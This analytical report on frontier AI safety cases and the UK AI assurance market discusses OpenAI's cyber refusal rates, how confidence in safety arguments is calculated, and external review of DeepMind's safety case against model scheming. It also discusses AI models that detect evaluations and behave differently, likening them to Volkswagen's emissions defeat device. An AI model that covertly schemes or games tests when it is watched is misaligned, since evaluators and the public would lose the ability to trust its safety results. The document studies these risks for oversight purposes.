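The case for release has to rest on safeguards, since OpenAI was not relying on inability. Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. In tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, or all but about one in twelve,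 up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much confidence an argument deserves

A long argument can be weak even if every step looks strong. Suppose a safety case has ten independent steps, all of them necessary, and each is 95% likely to hold. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To get 95% overall, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely.

Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for a small part of the cyber template. They imagined a developer who undertakes to notice a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. They gave these three claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for doubt about the assumptions behind them. Confidence in the seven-day limit came out at about 20%. Raising it to 95% would require about 99.3% for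 each of seven components, which they thought would be extremely difficult. (Seven days may also be too long. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, one copy of the model could carry out ten break-ins in that time.)

Assuming the steps are independent is questionable, since the same team and budget may lie behind several of them. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so ten steps with 5% doubt each leave at least 50% confidence. This lower bound holds however the steps are related, because the chance that at least one fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues are wrong to say that it also assumes independence. If all ten steps always held or failed together, confidence would be 95%. The same ten estimates are therefore compatible with anything from 50% to 95% confidence, depending on how the steps are connected, which developers seldom know.

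These figures measure confidence in the argument, and a system may be safe even if the argument for it is bad. They also tend to fall as an argument becomes more thorough, because every extra claim that is at all doubtful lowers the total. Safety engineers can adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create "an illusion of rigor".

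Supporting a claim in a safety case with separate arguments would make it more likely that at least one is sound. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 84%. In practice, the arguments may not be independent. For example, two sets of cyber tests that use the same prompting methods could easily fail for the same reason.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking assurance cases, puts less weight on probabilities. It requires a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Until somebody resolves a defeater or explicitly accepts the remaining risk, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that one count as unsupported, whatever probabilities people have assigned. This seems a better approach for frontier AI, where most of the probabilities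 would be guesses.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod review

People who set out to argue that a system is safe are likely to find evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers in the design. The people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years.

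Feakins and colleagues call exercises of this kind "paper safety" and worry that safety cases for frontier AI could become the same. They complain that AI safety cases mostly begin after the model is finished. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, as well as testing the finished planes. On this view, a developer should start the safety case before training and let it influence how the model is built.

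The usual response to the charge of bias is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a court, where the defence and prosecution each argue their side as strongly as they can. Staff from elsewhere in the company would first look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and outsiders would then do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the safety case's top claim is false. There is some evidence that outsiders notice problems. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident.

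The Nimrod also gives reason for caution about this reply. Its safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for signing off work it had not properly checked. The comparison with a court also overstates a reviewer's powers, because courts can compel people to hand over evidence, while an outside reviewer of an AI company usually sees only what the company chooses to show.

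### Published cases and their reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, DeepMind said, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

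*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests. But DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and the reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not establish whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model.

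The reviewers' most serious objection was to DeepMind's argument that, because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. They found little evidence for this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

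The CrowdStrike example refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, but the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas a saboteur has to get past colleagues who might recognise an attack. DeepMind could probably repair the premise by restricting it to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence that ordinary oversight catches saboteurs.

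Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published risk reports, which have a similar purpose. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed them in 2025 and 2026. The DeepMind reviewers consider METR's reviews the closest precedent for their own work, although they had only limited contact with the company they were reviewing.

Companies that build products on frontier models would also like to use these cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's case for one such customer, RobotCorp, with limited success. The case covered only deployment inside Google and DeepMind. It also assumed that people would oversee the model, so it arguably did not show inability. A customer cannot rely on the case without showing that its own oversight is good enough, which proved difficult in the RobotCorp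 trial.

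## Does a market for AI assurance produce justified trust?

The UK government wants private firms to supply much of the country's AI assurance. In 2021 the CDEI argued that regulators could not keep up with demand on their own, that many organisations would lack the skills to check every aspect of their AI, and that outsiders have little reason to believe a developer who vouches for its own product. It said a market of independent assessors would let regulators concentrate on risky, contentious or novel cases. The CDEI also wanted the industry for its economic benefits, noting that British cyber security employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

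DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) turned this into a programme. It argues that assurance gives businesses the confidence to adopt AI, and that adoption brings growth.

### How big is the market?

DSIT estimates that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with a gross value added of £1.01 billion. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it.) DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) classes 84 of these companies as specialists, which account for £0.36 billion of the total. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The total also includes consultancy and training, which an accountant would not call assurance. It is therefore a poor measure of how much independent assessment takes place, and DSIT accepts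 that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

DSIT has published two forecasts for the size of the UK's AI assurance market in 2035. The November 2024 forecast was £6.53 billion, about six and a half times the 2024 figure, which implies growth of about 18.5% a year. The September 2025 forecast was £18.8 billion, nearly nineteen times the 2024 figure, which implies about 30.5% a year. Frontier Economics produced the lower forecast for DSIT. Its *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that this forecast assumes the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers remain. The higher forecast assumes that the barriers to widespread AI adoption are removed.

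A June 2026 press release from BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, probably mixes these two forecasts. It gives the £18.8 billion forecast, then quotes Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, as saying that the market could grow "six-fold" over the next decade. techUK (2024) had used the same phrase for the £6.5 billion forecast, so Daley seems to have been repeating the old number. techUK's own statement on the same event, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), gives "nearly £19 billion". Daley also said that six-fold growth would come "if market barriers are addressed", but Frontier Economics expected that much growth even if they were not.

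The higher forecast deserves less confidence, because the roadmap doesn't show the calculation behind it. Feryal Clark, then the minister responsible, wrote in her foreword that the market could reach "over" £18.8 billion. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Clark (2025) said "as much as" £18.8 billion, which makes the number a maximum.

### Four barriers

DSIT's roadmap names four things that hold back third-party assurance: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

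Buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issues them, and the technical standards that assessors might follow are still being developed.

Assessors also need an unusual mix of skills. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied AI auditors for DSIT, found that they need to know about risk, regulation and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Courses in cyber security, data science and internal audit each teach part of this. Assurance firms mostly train their own staff because practical courses are scarce and the relevant ones are expensive.

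Companies withhold information from assessors partly because they fear losing trade secrets. Some also don't know what an assessor needs and worry about giving away too much. Secure enclaves can help in some cases by letting outsiders test a model in a protected computing environment without taking a copy of it. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such enclaves.

The last barrier DSIT lists is limited innovation. New AI capabilities require new tests, but the commercial incentive to invest in them is weak, and developers know far more about their systems than the firms that would have to design the tests.

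### Why DSIT chose to build a profession first

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register individual assessors, certify the processes they use, such as bias audits, or have UKAS accredit assurance firms. It chose to start with individual assessors.

It argued against starting with process certification on the grounds that assurance services are often made to order and best practice is unsettled, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Accrediting assurance firms would be difficult too, because their work varies so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and few standards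 exist to accredit them against.

This reverses the CDEI's 2021 view that accrediting narrow services, such as a single certification scheme, would be the practical first step. DSIT has a fair point that a code of ethics and a list of skills can come before detailed technical standards. But the missing standards will cause trouble for the profession too, because an examiner who certifies someone as a competent bias auditor needs some idea of what a competent bias audit is. DSIT partly concedes this by saying it would be premature to set up a regulated body now and suggesting that certification start with auditing, the more mature part of the field.

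The Ada Lovelace Institute, which examined the question in *Going Pro?* (2025), supports professionalising AI assurance. Lara Groves, one of its senior researchers, says in the BCS announcement that the institute's research found professionalisation would help companies demonstrate trustworthiness and help assurance serve the public interest. Because there is no AI assurance profession to study yet, this is a judgement about what one would do.

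### The consortium, the fund and the new government

DSIT's consortium for building the profession began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute. It has an initial one-year term to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a conference that September, described all three as under way.

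It is harder to tell how the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is being spent. DSIT had promised to open a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January, DSIT's notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announced a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before VAT, for NPL to set up a centre that develops ways of testing AI. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* says that it forms part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, about £500,000 is left for everyone else. But DSIT does not say in the notice which budget the money comes from, and with VAT the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the whole fund. In September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

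The government led by Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, seems to have kept the programme, although the evidence is indirect. The new centre asked for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first, in a consultation that ran until 9 October (Crick 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still treated the roadmap and the fund as current policy (2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The government's position on regulation is less clear. Breese describes it as struggling to agree on how far rules should go (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). This affects the assurance market because legal duties would create much of the demand.

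### Who pays the assessor

The company under assessment usually pays the assessor, agrees the scope and controls access to the system. Even a highly skilled assessor with excellent tools would still have an incentive to keep the company as a client. DSIT does not include this conflict of interest among its four barriers.

Suppose a company makes a hiring tool of doubtful quality, and any given assessor has a 30% chance of approving it. If the company tries three assessors who judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The company can then publish the favorable report and withhold the others. Even if every assessor was honest, employers who read that report cannot tell the tool from a good one.

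Companies can get a flattering result more simply by choosing what to have assessed. The CDEI warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission assurance selectively to protect their reputations and leave more serious problems alone. DSIT later reported that most buyers currently seek assurance to reduce risks to their reputation, which gives this worry some support. Frontier Economics also lists "positive externalities", meaning benefits to people other than the buyer, among the market's failings. Rejected job applicants gain from a thorough bias audit but don't pay for it, so the company will tend to buy less auditing than would be worthwhile if everyone's benefits were counted.

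The standard defence of such markets, that a firm that approves bad systems should lose its customers, depends on people finding out. An applicant whom a biased tool rejects will rarely learn why, and most people will not read the assessor's report. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT's researchers found that participants judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. Participants also said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-making developer. DSIT concluded that "shortcuts" such as quality marks can be an effective way to build trust, but a mark can have this effect even when no sound assessment supports it.

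The failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis is a warning for AI assurance. Banks that put together mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies to rate them. The agencies gave many of these securities their highest rating, triple-A, while ignoring the risk that large numbers of borrowers would default together. They had professional staff and decades of reputation to lose, which is roughly what DSIT hopes AI assessors will one day have. An agency with no conflict of interest could also have misjudged the correlation between defaults, but an agency paid by the issuer had little reason to look hard for that mistake.

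The CDEI's other example, Volkswagen, shows a different kind of failure. The company's software detected the official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on. The test figures were therefore accurate, although the CDEI calls them false, but the cars polluted far more on the road. Even an honest tester running the same test would have passed them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested presents much the same problem, and changing who pays for the test won't solve it. The CDEI's suggestion that companies let independent researchers look for faults and report them, as they do in cyber security, is more promising here.

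Assessors also need access to AI systems, which even a government may lack. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. A small commercial assessor whose client refuses a request has much less bargaining power.

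### Accreditation, oversight and other ways to pay

Accreditation, which the CDEI described as a way to "check the checkers", should exclude incompetent assessors and those with the most blatant conflicts of interest. But accredited firms still compete for fees from the companies they assess.

Supervising the auditors' actual work is a stronger remedy. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of firms that audit listed companies and punish bad audits. The British plan has no equivalent so far. Its code of ethics will be voluntary, and according to the CDEI, a practitioner would not need chartered status to practise. An assessor expelled from the profession could therefore keep selling assurance, though perhaps to fewer customers.

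Governments can also change who pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. When factories chose and paid their auditors, reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

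The Gujarat study is the best evidence that how auditors are paid and selected matters, although the researchers changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. AI assurance would also be harder to reform in this way. The Gujarat auditors measured known pollutants against legal limits, which made it possible to catch a false reading, whereas two AI assessors may disagree simply because they used different tests.

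In a milder version, the customer would pay for the assessment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for assurance in critical national infrastructure, UKAS certify firms that meet them, and public bodies hire those firms. A hospital or power company that commissions its own assessment would normally want to know about faults, while the developer may prefer not to. The customer would still need the developer's cooperation, so the contract for the AI system would have to guarantee access.

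### A statistic about bad tools

To illustrate that not all tools on the market work, DSIT's roadmap says that "as much as 38%" of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. This figure is DSIT's most striking evidence of poor quality, and it comes from *Risky Analysis*, a report by the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit. DSIT described the finding more carefully in 2024, when it wrote that more than 38% of the tools the Forum had assessed "either mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics.

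The Forum reviewed 18 tools, so the figure represents seven. The tools were mainly frameworks, guidance and toolkits from governments and international organisations, not products from British assurance firms. Among other things, the Forum objected that toolmakers had applied the American "four-fifths rule" in countries and settings it was not designed for. This rule of thumb from employment law treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination. The complaint about this popular metric is reasonable, and it shows that official guidance can spread a bad measure as easily as a company can. But it is weak evidence of how many commercial assurance tools are harmful.

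### What happened when New York required audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

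In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider cannot distinguish a company that uses no such tool from one that has interpreted the definition in its own favor or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues called this ambiguity "null compliance", and because of it their study cannot give a rate of lawbreaking.

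The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. This is better evidence than the earlier study provided that the problem lay partly with enforcement, although the cases are only potential and some of the employers may have complied.

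New York's experience reflects poorly on legal duties, but it is a weak argument for relying on voluntary demand, because the city let employers decide whether the law applied to them and then barely checked. A better law could define its scope by the kind of decision a tool informs, and require employers to register the tool and give a regulator the audit itself.

### Voluntary demand and legal duty

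Some demand for assurance exists without any law requiring it. techUK says that investors ask for evidence of assurance before investing, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and purchasers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. All three can lose money if a system fails, so they have a reason to care whether an assessment is accurate. But their interests don't cover every harm. An insurer, for example, will care about biased hiring only to the extent that it expects claims.

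Regulators could fill some of the gaps in their own sectors. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, asked whether companies need more guidance on assurance as they adopt AI in its consultation *AI assurance in the energy sector*, which closed in August 2026. Such guidance would give assessors clearer criteria, but companies could still decline to hire one.

Illinois has gone further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Requiring an audit every year stops a company from avoiding scrutiny altogether, but does not by itself stop it from looking for a lenient auditor.

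The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing their auditors before those standards are set.
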